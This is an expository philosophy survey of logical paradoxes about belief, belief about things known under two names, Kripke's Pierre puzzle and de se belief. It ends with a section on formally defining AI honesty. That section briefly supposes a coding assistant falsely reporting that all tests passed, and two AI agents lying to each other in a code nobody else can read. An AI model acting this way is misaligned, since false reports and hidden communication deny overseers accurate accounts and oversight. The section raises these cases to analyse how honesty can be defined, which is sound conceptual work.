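One can also leave the language as it is and restrict the principles about knowledge and belief. In the 1980s Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque identified a class of sentences for which the usual principles are consistent even when belief is a predicate. Roughly, these are the sentences that correspond to ones we could have written with an operator. The class includes "it is raining" but not d, so line 2 of Montague's derivation is no longer an axiom. This mattered to researchers in artificial intelligence because, as *Syntactical treatments of propositional attitudes* (Morreau and Kraus 1998) explains, they found predicates attractive for representing what agents know and believe.

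The original class leaves out sentences that quantify over what people believe, the very sentences that made predicates useful. Morreau and Kraus extend the class to some of them, so that Mary can, without paradox, have beliefs about whether everything Tom believes is true.

This approach keeps classical logic and full use of the predicate, but it doesn't explain why the principles fail where they do. If Mary knows d, then surely d is true, because that is part of what knowledge is. A theory can leave this out without denying it, but the only reason for leaving out this apparent truth is that including it would lead to paradox. A general claim such as "everything Mary knows is true" must also be restricted in the same way, so it no longer covers everything she knows.

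### Fixed-point semantics

Kripke's own proposal for truth starts with a truth predicate that does not yet apply to anything, and builds up its interpretation in stages. At the first stage we count "snow is white" as true, because snow is white. At the next we count "'Snow is white' is true" as true, and so on. Sentences whose truth ultimately depends on facts about things like snow all get a truth value at some stage. Eventually we reach a stage at which nothing changes, called a fixed point, where a sentence A has the same status as "A is true". The liar sentence never gets a value, because it could only get one if it already had one.

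To include belief, we carry out this construction at every possible world at once, and count Mary as believing a sentence if it is true at every world compatible with her beliefs. Halbach and Welch, and also Stern, developed semantics of this kind for predicates such as "is necessary". Neither the sentence d nor the claim that Mary knows d gets a truth value. Montague's derivation then fails at line 4, where we infer "not K([d])" from "if K([d]), then not K([d])". This inference requires that Mary either knows d or doesn't, which we may not assume when K([d]) has no truth value.

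The fixed-point approach allows self-reference and fits the way people use "true", since whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on the facts, as in the Nixon example. But it gives up the classical law that every sentence is either true or not. This is a particular problem for general claims about belief. If there is no fact about whether Mary believes d, then even "Mary believes everything she believes" has no truth value, because d is one of its instances. Also, when we describe the semantics, we say that d is neither true nor false, but we can't truly say this in the language we are describing.

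Nicolai and Stern explain that other semantic theories are mathematically close to Kripke's. Some treat paradoxical sentences as both true and false, and give up the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Others keep every classical inference but do not always let us chain inferences together. Like Kripke's theory, each of these gives up some logical principle, though a different one.

Asher applied Kripke's method to propositional quantifiers. In his theory, we may infer an instance from an established generalisation, but we may not assert the conditional "if the generalisation holds, so does the instance". This blocks line 2 of Prior's proof. It also means that we can't always suppose that everything Mary believes is true and see what follows.

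### Bacon's restriction of universal instantiation

Bacon explores a different restriction and motivates it by opacity. Suppose Simon believes that Hesperus is bright but doesn't believe that Phosphorus is bright, although both are Venus. If we may replace a name in an opaque context with a variable, we get:

> ∃x ∃y (x = y, Simon believes that x is bright, and Simon does not believe that y is bright)

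This seems absurd because, unlike names, variables do not present Venus in different ways. Bacon therefore denies that we may generalise from a name in an opaque context. This denial has independent support, since many people believe that Jack the Ripper committed the Whitechapel murders, but there is nobody of whom they believe that he committed them, because they don't know who did.

The same restriction applies to sentences. "Simon said that" creates an opaque context, so we can't infer from what Simon said that there is something he said. Suppose Simon says that nothing he is saying is true. On Bacon's account:

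> Simon said that nothing he said was true.
>
> For no p did Simon say that p.
>
> For some p, the proposition that p is the proposition that nothing Simon said was true.

The third claim distinguishes this account from theories on which paradoxical sentences express nothing, as "Pegasus" names nothing, and so fall outside generalisations about propositions. Bacon can still apply a law such as "for every p and q, p or q is the same as q or p" to Simon's sentence, because the variables in that law do not follow words like "says that". Simon's remark can also serve a purpose, since his audience may come to believe that nothing he said was true, even if there is nothing that they have come to believe.

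Bacon proves that the account is consistent by describing a model whose possible worlds are two separate copies of the natural numbers. The proposition Simon says at a world covers corresponding worlds in both copies, but the quantifier at that world ranges only over sets of worlds from one copy. So what he says is generally outside the quantifier's range, although some proposition in the range agrees with it at every world that matters. In this model, Simon can say anything the language can express without saying anything else.

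But the restriction blocks inferences that both readings of belief reports were supposed to explain. If Simon and Daniel each believe that Sharon is funny, we can no longer infer by logic alone that there is something they both believe. The argument about rain fails too. In "for every p, if Mary believes that p, then p", one occurrence of p follows "believes that", so we can't put "it is raining" in its place. Bacon accepts that the corresponding generalisation about knowledge, "for every p, if Mary knows that p, then p", is too weak to imply its instances, so we have to assert the instances as a schema. He replies that classical logic also needs a schema, universal instantiation. But that one schema covers all generalisations, whereas Bacon's account needs a further schema for each such claim about what people know or believe. Schemas also don't help people who, like the detective, don't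 know what Mary believes.

Bacon says he is inclined to accept Prior's theorem. Accepting it lets us keep logic unchanged, but it also means accepting a surprising limit on what people can think or say at a given moment.

### The Russell–Myhill argument

Prior's theorem is a surprising consequence of ∀p, but it doesn't contradict anything unless we assume that Mary can think only one thing. A stronger result follows if we also distinguish contents as finely as sentences. Russell found the argument for it in 1903, and John Myhill rediscovered it in 1958.

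For any condition that propositions can meet, there is a proposition that everything meeting that condition is true. For example, the condition of being believed by Mary gives the proposition that everything Mary believes is true. If propositions differ whenever the sentences expressing them do, different conditions give different propositions, so each of these propositions is about exactly one condition. Some of them meet their own conditions and others don't. The proposition that everything Mary believes is true meets its own condition if Mary believes it.

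Let R be the condition of being a proposition of this kind that does not meet its own condition, and let r be the proposition that everything meeting R is true. Since r's condition is R, r meets R if and only if it does not. This is the contradiction from the earlier version of Cantor's theorem, with propositions as the objects.

The argument applies to any theory that lets us quantify over all conditions on propositions and distinguishes propositions this finely. Structured propositions of the kind ⟨LIKE, Mary, Bill⟩ are the standard target, since they are identical only if their parts are. It also applies to Fregean thoughts if thoughts about different conditions must differ. Refusing to treat propositions as objects does not avoid the argument, because Prior could express it with his connective "the proposition that p is the same as the proposition that q", together with variables that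 take the place of operators such as "Mary believes that". It would then refute a cancellation rule for operators: if "for every p, if O(p) then p" says the same as "for every p, if O*(p) then p", then O and O* apply in the same cases. Sayward rejected a similar rule for sentences on different grounds.

If propositions are sets of possible worlds, the argument fails at the step from different conditions to different propositions. Take the condition of being the proposition that 2+2=5, and the condition of being either that proposition or the proposition that snow is white. The conditions differ, but for each one, there is no world where everything that meets it is true, so both correspond to the empty set. The argument also doesn't apply to the view that people believe sentences, because a language has no expression for most conditions. Montague's and Thomason's results are the challenge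 to that view.

A philosopher who wants fine-grained contents can arrange them in a hierarchy, as Russell eventually did, or limit which conditions there are. Someone who does neither has to divide contents less finely than sentences. Those contents need not be sets of possible worlds, but some different sentences must express the same belief.

### Whether paradox favours operators

Philosophers commonly take Montague's result as a reason to treat necessity, knowledge and belief as operators. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, argues that paradox has led to an unwarranted relative lack of interest in predicates of sentences. Stern goes further and holds that the paradoxes should have no bearing on the choice between predicates and operators. In his view, whether paradox arises depends on how much a language can express. An operator language without quantifiers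 avoids paradox because it can't express generalisations or refer to its own sentences. A predicate language also avoids it if we remove its means of self-reference. English has pronouns and demonstratives that pick out sentences and assertions, and quantifiers that generalise over them, so an account of English has to deal with paradox whether it treats "believes" as a predicate or an operator.

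One could argue that the paradoxes favour predicates. Montague's contradiction depends on principles about knowledge, which we might revise, whereas Prior's theorem depends only on the logic of "every". Stern considers this argument but finds it premature, because there are consistent logics of belief with propositional quantifiers. The best known take contents to be sets of worlds.

These consistent logics also show that the two cases differ slightly. Montague's principles lead to a contradiction when combined with names for sentences, but the same principles for an operator, combined with classical quantifiers over sets of worlds, lead to Prior's theorem, which is odd but consistent. So a defender of operators can claim an advantage over people who say belief is a relation to sentences.

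The operator view loses this advantage when compared with the view that belief is a relation to propositions. Bacon describes a minimal theory of propositions as objects, in which "that" turns a sentence into a name and "is true" turns the name back into a sentence. The theory is consistent, and it lets us replace "the proposition that it is raining is true" with "it is raining" everywhere. It becomes paradoxical only if we add that propositions have enough sentence-like structure for us to construct something like d. Prior's theorem also holds in this theory, with "every proposition" in place of ∀p. A philosopher who takes belief to be a relation to unstructured propositions can therefore have the same consistent logic as one who uses an operator, but has the same trouble explaining how Mary could think at noon only that everything she thinks at noon is false.

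## Belief about a thing known under two names

The quantifiers in Prior's theorem generalise over what a person believes. We can also generalise over the people and things that a belief is about, which leads to a different puzzle. *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (Quine 1956) introduces it with a man called Ralph, who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in suspicious circumstances and thinks this man is a spy. Ralph also knows a little about a grey-haired man, a pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. He is sure that this man is not a spy. Ralph doesn't know that they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. The puzzle is whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy.

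### Believing in spies and suspecting someone

"Ralph believes that someone is a spy" has two meanings. Let B now stand for "Ralph believes that":

> B(∃x Spy(x))
>
> ∃x B(Spy(x))

The first formula means that Ralph believes there are spies, as most people do. It reports a de dicto belief, a belief that the content of a certain sentence is true. The second formula means that there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy. It reports a de re belief, a belief about a particular thing that it has some property.

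Reports that contain a description can be ambiguous in the same way. Aloni, in *Individual Concepts in Modal Predicate Logic*, gives the example "Ralph believes that the president of Russia is bald". Suppose Putin is president but Ralph thinks Yeltsin still is. On the de dicto reading, the description is part of how Ralph thinks of the man, and he has Yeltsin in mind. On the de re reading, we use the description ourselves to pick out Putin, and we are saying that Ralph believes him to be bald. We could just as well call him "Putin".

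Quine thought that formulas like ∃x B(Spy(x)) were dubious, because the quantifier stands outside an opaque context and the variable inside it. A variable stands for a thing regardless of how we refer to it. But whether "Ralph believes that ... is a spy" is true seems to depend on whether we fill the gap with "the man in the brown hat" or "the man at the beach". If so, the phrase isn't true or false of Ortcutt himself, and it makes no sense to say that it is true of some x. Quine compared this to quotation, where "'Cicero' contains six letters" is true, but we can't infer "∃x ('x' contains six letters)", which has nothing to do with Cicero and includes a false claim about the letter x.

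Yet we can't simply do without de re reports. *Quantifying In* (Kaplan 1968) recounts Bertrand Russell's story of a man who told an acquaintance, "I thought that your yacht was longer than it is". He meant that the yacht has a certain length and that he had thought it was longer than that, not that he had thought it was longer than itself. The final "that" acts as a variable inside the report of what he thought, and the length it stands for is specified outside that report.

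### Three ways to write down Ralph's beliefs

With a belief operator, Ralph's two beliefs about Ortcutt are easy to write:

> ∃x (x = Ortcutt, and B(Spy(x)))
>
> ∃x (x = Ortcutt, and B(not Spy(x)))

The formulas cause trouble when we interpret them in Hintikka's semantics, where Ralph believes whatever holds at every world compatible with his beliefs, and a variable normally stands for the same individual at every world. Ortcutt must then both be a spy and not be a spy at each of these worlds, so no world is compatible with Ralph's beliefs. It follows that Ralph believes everything or, if we add axiom D, that his case is impossible. But as Aloni says, Ralph is not "logically insane"; he just lacks a piece of information.

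The same semantics has another odd consequence, which Alonzo Church illustrated with King George IV. For every x and y, if x is y, then George IV believes that x is y, so he could never meet someone twice without realising that it was the same person. If his beliefs are consistent, then x is y whenever he believes that it is, and two things are distinct whenever he believes that they are. The problem arises because two variables that stand for the same thing must stand for the same thing at every world, whereas the names "Superman" and "Clark Kent" can stand for different people at the worlds compatible with Lois Lane's beliefs.

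If belief is a relation to sentences, we can't even write the de re report in the obvious way:

> ∃x Believes(Ralph, "x is a spy")

The x inside the quotation marks is only a letter, so the quantifier has nothing to govern. Quine's solution is to give belief a further place for the object:

> Believes(Ralph, "y is a spy", Ortcutt)

Quine reads this as "Ralph believes 'y is a spy' satisfied by Ortcutt". A thing satisfies an open sentence, one with a free variable, if the sentence is true of it. "Ortcutt" stands outside the quotation marks, so we can replace it with a variable and generalise. Quine first states the relation using the attribute of being a spy instead of an open sentence, but he distrusts attributes as much as propositions. He adds that the believer need not speak the language of the sentence. We can describe a mouse's fear of a cat with an English sentence, much as we can describe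 a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise.

A belief about two people needs two further places, and a belief about three needs three. Volker Halbach, in his chapter of Nicolai and Stern's volume, considers the same problem for necessity. He finds it clumsy to have a separate predicate for each number of objects, and points out that we then can't easily generalise over open sentences whatever the number of their variables. He borrows a device that Alfred Tarski used for truth, a single predicate that applies to an open sentence and an assignment, which matches objects to variables. Adapted to belief, it gives:

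> Believes(Tom, "y denounced z", ⟨Cicero, Catiline⟩)

Halbach warns that epistemic notions may be harder to treat in this way than necessity, and Ralph's case shows one reason why. The assignment contains Ortcutt himself but not how Ralph thinks of him. Ralph therefore believes both that Ortcutt satisfies "y is a spy" and that he satisfies "y is not a spy".

Quine accepts this result. He denies that Ralph is inconsistent, because the two claims don't imply that Ralph believes "y is a spy and y is not a spy" satisfied by Ortcutt. But we often want to combine someone's beliefs about a thing. If Ralph noticed at the beach that a man was tall and that he was grey-haired, he surely believes of that man that he is tall and grey-haired. Quine's relation contains only Ralph, an open sentence and Ortcutt, so it doesn't show which of his beliefs about Ortcutt Ralph can combine.

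If belief is a relation to propositions, Bealer's square brackets avoid the trapped variable, because what "[x is a spy]" names depends on the value of x. But if the proposition is structured and contains Ortcutt himself, the man in the brown hat and the man at the beach contribute the same thing to it, so Ralph believes both the proposition and its negation.

### Vivid names

One repair is to take account of how Ralph picks Ortcutt out. In the simplest version, Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy if he accepts a sentence of the form "X is a spy", where X is a name or description that in fact refers to Ortcutt. Ralph accepts "The man in the brown hat is a spy", so he believes Ortcutt to be a spy. He also accepts "The man at the beach is not a spy", so he believes Ortcutt not to be a spy. His beliefs are consistent because he thinks the two descriptions refer to different men.

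Kaplan showed that this version is too easy to satisfy. Suppose Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them have the same height, but suspects nobody in particular. He then believes that the shortest spy is a spy. If "the shortest spy" counts as a way of picking someone out, there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. In the same way, Ralph would believe Putin to be the president of Russia just because he believes that the president of Russia is the president of Russia, even if he thinks Yeltsin holds the office.

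Kaplan's remedy allows only some names. As Aloni summarises it, the name must stand for Ortcutt, be a name of him for Ralph, which requires a causal connection such as having seen him, and be sufficiently vivid. "The shortest spy" doesn't qualify, because Ralph has had no dealings with the man and has no real conception of him. The two descriptions from Quine's story do meet the conditions, so Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy and also believes him not to be one, but he has no contradictory belief.

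On this account, the quantifier ranges over names, which removes the problem of the trapped variable. We can say that there is a vivid name of Ortcutt such that Ralph believes the sentence formed by writing that name before "is a spy". Kaplan was developing Frege's idea that words in opaque contexts don't stand for what they usually do. As an analogy, he notes that "F.D.R." usually stands for the president but stands for a television show in "F.D.R. ran on television only once". If what words stand for changes in a similar way in belief reports, ordinary logic applies to them once we know what they stand for there.

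Aloni uses two of Andrea Bonomi's stories to argue that no condition on the believer's mind can be right in every case. In one, Swann has found out that his wife Odette has a lover and plans to kill him, but doesn't know who he is. The lover is the chief of the army. A member of the security staff who knows this warns his colleagues, "Swann wants to kill the chief of the army". The warning seems true, and it saves a life, although Swann can pick out his intended victim only by the description "Odette's lover". But if we relax Kaplan's conditions to allow this description, we also have to accept that Swann believes of the chief of the army that he is Odette's lover, which seems false.

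In the other story, Pio goes to the theatre in a jacket borrowed from Ugo. Leo sees Pio, takes him for Ugo, and says, "That person has climbed the Cervino". Leo has a vivid, causally grounded way of thinking of Pio, yet two months later it would be odd to say "Leo believes that Pio has climbed the Cervino", since Leo knows that Pio hates climbing. But on the night itself, if Leo goes to congratulate Pio and someone asks why, the same sentence seems a good answer. Leo's relevant beliefs are the same on both occasions, so the difference must come from the conversation.

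### Methods of identification

In Aloni's own theory, each conversation supplies a way of identifying people, which she calls a conceptual cover. A cover is a set of individual concepts, each of which picks out one person at every world. At any given world, each person must be picked out by exactly one concept in the set.

Her model of Ralph's case has two worlds, the actual one and the one that Ralph takes to be actual. It also contains a second man, Porcutt, who is a spy at both worlds, while Ortcutt is a spy at neither. Four concepts are possible:

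| Concept | Person at the actual world | Person at Ralph's world | Is he a spy at Ralph's world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (the man at the beach) | Ortcutt | Ortcutt | no |
| b | Porcutt | Porcutt | yes |
| c (the man in the brown hat) | Ortcutt | Porcutt | yes |
| d | Porcutt | Ortcutt | no |

There are exactly two covers, one made up of a and b, the other of c and d. A set containing both a and c is not a cover, because it would pick out Ortcutt twice at the actual world and leave Porcutt out. To evaluate "Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy", we take the concept in the current cover that actually picks out Ortcutt and check whether the person it picks out at Ralph's world is a spy. This concept is a in the first cover, which makes the report false, and c in the second, which makes it true. So Aloni's answer to Quine's question of whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy is that it depends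 on which cover is in use.

Aloni doesn't allow a and c in the same set because two ways of identifying people can pick out the same person at one world and different people at another, whereas people can't be identical at one world and distinct at another. Excluding overlaps lets her say that de re beliefs are about individuals, each identified in one definite way. Overlaps would also make "Ralph does not believe Ortcutt to be a spy" ambiguous. It could mean that Ralph doesn't believe it under any concept, or only that there is some concept under which he doesn't. Speakers don't seem to notice any such ambiguity.

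Ralph's beliefs are consistent on this theory, since there is a world where everything he believes is true. But we can't truly report both of his beliefs about Ortcutt without changing covers. Aloni thinks this is why the story is puzzling. Quine has made both covers salient, and readers have to choose one for each report.

The theory doesn't rule out a cover that contains "the shortest spy", so Aloni relies on principles of conversation to exclude it. We avoid changing covers without good reason, and we expect speakers to say something informative. With that cover, "there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy" would be trivial. She illustrates this with a story from Bas van Fraassen. A college registrar tells Susan to ask for a larger allowance from home, and her mother exclaims, "He must think I am rich!" This is acceptable, although the registrar knows the speaker only as Susan's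 mother. She could not acceptably say "He must think I am your mother", because the remark is trivial if we identify her as Susan's mother.

These principles don't explain one of Aloni's examples. In it, Ortcutt is the shortest spy, but Ralph doesn't know this. Ralph would accept "The shortest spy is fat" but not "Ortcutt is fat". With a suitable cover, "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is fat" would be true and informative, yet people reject it, so something else must limit which covers are available in a conversation.

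### Notions and guises

Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, look for what identifies the object in the believer's head. Their main example comes from Mark Twain's *The Prince and the Pauper*. Miles Hendon meets a boy in rags and doesn't bow to him, because he doesn't realise that the boy is Prince Edward Tudor. It seems right to say both of these things:

> Miles did not believe that he was of royal blood.
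>
> Miles believed that Edward Tudor was of royal blood.

Here "he" refers to the boy. Crimmins and Perry hold that "he" and "Edward Tudor" each contribute only Edward to the proposition, so the same proposition appears in both reports. To explain how both reports can be true, they treat beliefs as particular things in the head that come and go and cause actions, as headaches do. Miles believes a proposition by having a belief with that proposition as its content. Beliefs contain notions, which are mental representations of individuals. Miles has one notion of the prince he has heard about and another of the boy in front of him, and he hasn't connected the two.

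On their view, a belief report is partly about a notion that none of its words names. Similarly, people who say "It is raining" usually mean that it is raining in a certain place, though they don't mention which. The choice between "he" and "Edward Tudor" helps the audience work out which notion the speaker means. The first report is about Miles's notion of the ragged boy, and it is true because Miles has no belief that contains that notion and has the content that Edward is of royal blood.

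The theory implies that Ralph believes both a proposition about Ortcutt and its negation. Crimmins and Perry would not call him illogical, since in their view someone who fails to connect two notions of one person "is guilty of no internal inconsistency". If Ralph learned that his two notions were of the same man, he could link or merge them, and would then have to give up one of the beliefs. The theory also explains why Ralph can combine "he is tall" with "he is grey-haired", which involve the same notion, but not "he is a spy" with "he is not a spy", which involve different ones.

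Salmon (1995), in *Being of Two Minds*, also concludes that Ralph both believes and disbelieves the same proposition, where disbelieving a proposition means believing its negation. He therefore rejects the principle that nobody ever does both. In his view, Ralph mistakes one proposition for two, just as he mistakes one man for two. Salmon proposes analysing the two-place relation of belief in terms of a three-place relation, BEL, between a person, a proposition and a way of taking the proposition, which philosophers often call a guise.

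Salmon had set out the theory in his book *Frege's Puzzle* (1986), where he distinguished withholding belief from failing to believe:

"Ralph believes p" means that, for some guise g, BEL(Ralph, p, g). "Ralph withholds belief from p" means that, for some guise g, Ralph grasps p under g but BEL(Ralph, p, g) does not hold.

Ralph fails to believe p only if he lacks the BEL relation to it under every guise. He can therefore believe that Ortcutt is a spy and also withhold belief from that proposition, because he accepts it under one guise and not under another. Similarly, Miles believes that the ragged boy is of royal blood but withholds belief from that proposition under the guise connected with what he sees.

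On Salmon's account, "Miles did not believe that he was of royal blood" is false, and Lois Lane does believe that Clark Kent is strong. Most people would say the opposite. Crimmins and Perry criticise Salmon and others for explaining away such strong intuitions as an illusion produced by what the reports suggest. The advantage of Salmon's theory is that a report's truth doesn't depend on unspoken references to notions. Crimmins and Perry's account fits the intuitions, but someone who overhears a report must work out which notion it is about before judging whether it is true.

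### Pierre

We usually find out what people believe from what they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two principles that connect acceptance with belief, the first of which Saul Kripke named in 1979. Slightly simplified, they are:

> Disquotation: If someone sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence, they believe what it says.
>
> Converse disquotation: If someone sincerely, reflectively and competently denies a sentence or withholds acceptance from it, they do not believe what it says.

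Both views have to allow for context. If Mary accepts "I am hungry", she believes what the sentence expresses when she uses it, not what it expresses when Tom does.

Philosophers had used principles like these to argue against John Stuart Mill's view that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence says. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong", so by disquotation she believes that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not. If we may swap the names, she also believes that Clark Kent is strong, and her beliefs are contradictory. But she is rational, so it seems we may not swap them.

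Kripke replied with a case in which nobody swaps names. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears wonderful things about a city called "Londres", and accepts "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an unattractive part of London, picks up English from the people around him, and accepts "London is not pretty". He never realises that London is the city he heard about in France. To describe him in English, we need a principle of translation, that if a sentence expresses a truth in one language, its translation into another expresses a truth too. The derivation then runs:

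> 1. "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true. (he accepts "Londres est jolie"; disquotation in French)
>
> 2. Pierre believes that London is pretty. (from 1, by translation)
>
> 3. Pierre believes that London is not pretty. (he accepts "London is not pretty"; disquotation)
>
> 4. Pierre does not believe that London is pretty. (he rejects "London is pretty"; converse disquotation)

Lines 2 and 3 give Pierre contradictory beliefs, although he reasons perfectly well. Lines 2 and 4 are worse, because in them we contradict ourselves. The handout *Kripke's puzzle about belief* notes that the steps almost exactly parallel those of the argument against Mill. If the same trouble arises without swapping names, the argument about Lois doesn't show that swapping them causes it.

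Nagasawa (2008) explains in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle* that the puzzle doesn't require the principle of translation either, so it remains even if translating "Londres" as "London" counts as swapping names. In another of Kripke's cases, which involves only one language and one name, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a politician called Paderewski. He assumes that they are two men, though they are the same man. He accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" when he has the pianist in mind and rejects it when he has the politician in mind.

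The puzzle depends on Kripke's claim, quoted in *Disquotation and Proper Names* (2005), that anyone with contradictory beliefs is in principle in a position to notice and correct them. Pierre can't do this by reflection alone, because only a fact about geography could reveal his mistake. Salmon therefore gives up the claim and says that Pierre believes and disbelieves the same proposition. He adds a case where Pierre also learns Italian from the people around him, takes "Londra" for a third city, and has no opinion about whether it is pretty. Pierre then believes, disbelieves and suspends judgement about the same proposition.

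Crimmins and Perry say that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true if it is about the notion he formed in France and false if it is about the one he formed in London. Aloni similarly evaluates the reports with different covers, but she has to treat them as de re, whereas Kripke insisted that they were de dicto. Laurier takes a related view, that Kripke's examples are variants either of Quine's problem about de re belief or of an older puzzle about swapping synonyms.

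*Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* responds instead that we are not entitled to attribute either belief to Pierre. This is hard to accept for his time in France, when he was no different from any other French speaker who had heard that London was pretty. He has not since changed his mind about the city he heard of.

Frege might have said that each person's "London" belongs to a private language, so that we can't use our own word to report Pierre's belief unless we attach the same sense to it as he does. But Salmon points out that similar cases arise with ordinary words such as "ketchup" and "catsup". It is much less plausible that the meanings of those words are private.

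### Beliefs about oneself

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry described how he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper. He had already believed of a certain person, who was in fact Perry, that he was making a mess. But he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe what he would express with "I am making a mess". Philosophers call this a de se belief, a belief about oneself as oneself.

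None of the formulas for de re belief captures it. Quine's version of "Someone believes he is Napoleon" is, in effect:

> ∃w Believes(w, "y is Napoleon", w)

Like Bealer's formula for "x believes that he believes something", this doesn't require a first-person thought. The man who mistook his reflection for a stranger satisfies it if he believes that the stranger is Napoleon.

Reports that contain the word "I" don't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Bob Smith saying, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics". His "I" reflects how he thinks of himself and gives no information about how Alice thinks of him. If the word attributed his first-person way of thinking to Alice, the report would be about her expectations for herself.

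David Lewis argued in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) that such beliefs can't have propositions as their objects. He imagined two gods who know every proposition that is true at their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Each god could still learn this, but if a proposition is a set of worlds, he wouldn't be learning a new proposition, because he already knows exactly which world is his.

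Lewis concluded that the objects of belief are properties, and that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Perry, for example, ascribes to himself the property of making a mess. Beliefs that aren't about oneself also fit this pattern. To believe that snow is white is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where snow is white.

Lewis extended the proposal to de re belief. Ralph ascribes to himself the properties of having glimpsed a man in a brown hat who is a spy and of having seen a man at the beach who is not a spy. One person could have both properties, so Ralph is consistent. Both beliefs are about Ortcutt because Ortcutt is the man Ralph glimpsed and the man he saw at the beach. Like Kaplan, Lewis had to restrict which relations count, since otherwise Ralph could believe of a particular person that he is a spy merely by believing that the shortest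 spy is a spy.

Perry himself still held that people believe propositions, but he distinguished propositions from belief states. Two shoppers who each think "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, which explains why both stop and check their sacks, but they believe different propositions, one about each of them. Crimmins and Perry similarly describe ideas whose content depends on circumstances. For example, each of us has an idea of being the one we are addressing, which plays the same role for everyone but stands for different properties on different occasions.

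Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *The Inessential Indexical* that de se beliefs are only another example of opacity and need no special treatment. Lois might rush to help Superman but do nothing when she hears that Clark Kent is in danger, and nobody concludes that beliefs about Superman have a special kind of object. This weakens Perry's argument from action, but it doesn't answer Lewis's. Opacity usually goes with ignorance of some fact, such as that Superman is Clark Kent, and Lewis's gods know all the facts of that kind. A critic can still deny that Lewis's case is possible, or insist that propositions are more fine-grained than sets of worlds.

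### What the cases mean for the two readings

The operator reading handles de re belief more easily than theories on which people believe quoted sentences, because it lets a variable follow "believes that" just as a name can. It has no such advantage over the view that belief is a relation to propositions, since Bealer's brackets also allow variables in the belief clause. And allowing variables doesn't explain what Ralph believes, because with plain variables Hintikka's semantics makes his beliefs impossible to satisfy.

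Pierre's case shows that the words of a belief report can leave out information about the belief. The report "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is the same whichever part of his life we have in mind. The operator reading therefore can't explain opacity here by a difference in the sentences that follow "believes that", and the relational reading can't say that different that-clauses name different propositions, because there is only one that-clause. Both readings need notions, guises, methods of identification or something similar.

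Both the relational reading and the operator reading can include guises. On the relational reading, belief becomes a relation between Ralph, a proposition and a guise. On the operator reading, we can write "Ralph believes, under guise g, that Ortcutt is a spy", where "Ralph" and "g" are names but a whole sentence still gives the content. The guise is an object on either reading, but it isn't what Ralph believes. One can therefore accept guises, or the concrete notions of Crimmins and Perry, without accepting that contents are objects.

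The choice among these theories matters more than the choice between the two readings when we ask whether someone's beliefs are consistent. On the operator reading, "Ralph has contradictory beliefs" becomes:

> ∃p (B(p), and B(it is not the case that p))

Followers of Salmon can accept this formula, or its counterpart with a variable for propositions, because they think there is one content that Ralph both believes and disbelieves. In Aloni's model the formula is false. The content that the man in the brown hat is a spy and the content that the man at the beach is not a spy are both true at Ralph's world, so neither is the negation of the other.

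De se belief also troubles both readings. If Lewis is right, a defender of the relational reading must say that "Mary believes that she is hungry" relates Mary to a property instead of a proposition. A defender of the operator reading can use "Mary believes herself to be ..." and fill the gap with "hungry", which is an adjective and doesn't name anything. But a property isn't true or false. It is only true of some people and false of others. "Everything Mary believes is true" then becomes, on the operator reading:

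> ∀F (if Mary believes herself to be F, then Mary is F)

Treating belief as ascribing a property to oneself works when we consider Mary by herself, but not when we compare her with someone else. Suppose Mary thinks "I am hungry" and Tom thinks "I am not hungry". They ascribe contradictory properties to themselves, yet they don't disagree. If Tom thinks that Mary is hungry, he agrees with her, but he ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where Mary is hungry, while she ascribes to herself the property of being hungry. So "Tom believes everything Mary believes" no longer means simply that he ascribes to himself every property she ascribes to herself. To compare their beliefs, we have to work out whom Mary's "I" refers to, and that brings back the propositions about particular people that Lewis's gods already knew.

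## Whether a definition of AI honesty must quantify over what the system believes

"Everything Mary believes is true" compares beliefs with the facts. A standard of honesty compares beliefs with statements: an honest AI system says only what it believes. We can write this standard in three ways. One is a schema, with an instance for each sentence that we put in place of A:

> If the system says that A, then the system believes that A.

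The other two are general claims. With S for "the system says that" and B for "the system believes that", the operator form is:

> ∀p (if S(p), then B(p))

On the relational reading, with s as a name for the system, it is:

> ∀x (if Says(s, x), then Believes(s, x))

None of these mentions truth. Truthfulness, which means saying only what is true, is a different standard:

> ∀p (if S(p), then p)
>
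> ∀x (if Says(s, x), then T(x))

A system can honestly report a mistaken belief, and it can be truthful without being honest if it says something true that it doesn't believe. Because honesty can be defined without referring to truth, the definition also avoids the trouble logicians have when they treat belief as an operator and truth as a predicate. "Says that" and "believes that" have the same grammar, so one variable can follow both.

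The trouble returns if we treat the text a system produces as what it says. Text is a string of characters, and a system can't believe a string unless the objects of belief are sentences. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, give the example "Today is opposite day. The sky is not blue." The second sentence may mean that the sky is not blue or, because of the first, that it is blue. If the system believes the sky is blue, then only on the first reading has it said something it disbelieves. So someone has to work out the content of a statement before applying any of the three forms to it.

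### What each form can do

We need only one instance of the schema, and no quantifier, to judge a single answer. For example, a coding assistant breaks the standard if it says that all the tests passed but doesn't believe that they all did.

The schema fails when we don't know the content of a lie. Suppose two AI agents exchange messages in a code that nobody else can read, and other evidence shows that one told the other something it didn't believe. An investigator can report that for some p, the agent said that p and did not believe that p. With only the schema, the investigator can't identify an instance to deny, like the detective who doesn't know what Mary believes about the theft.

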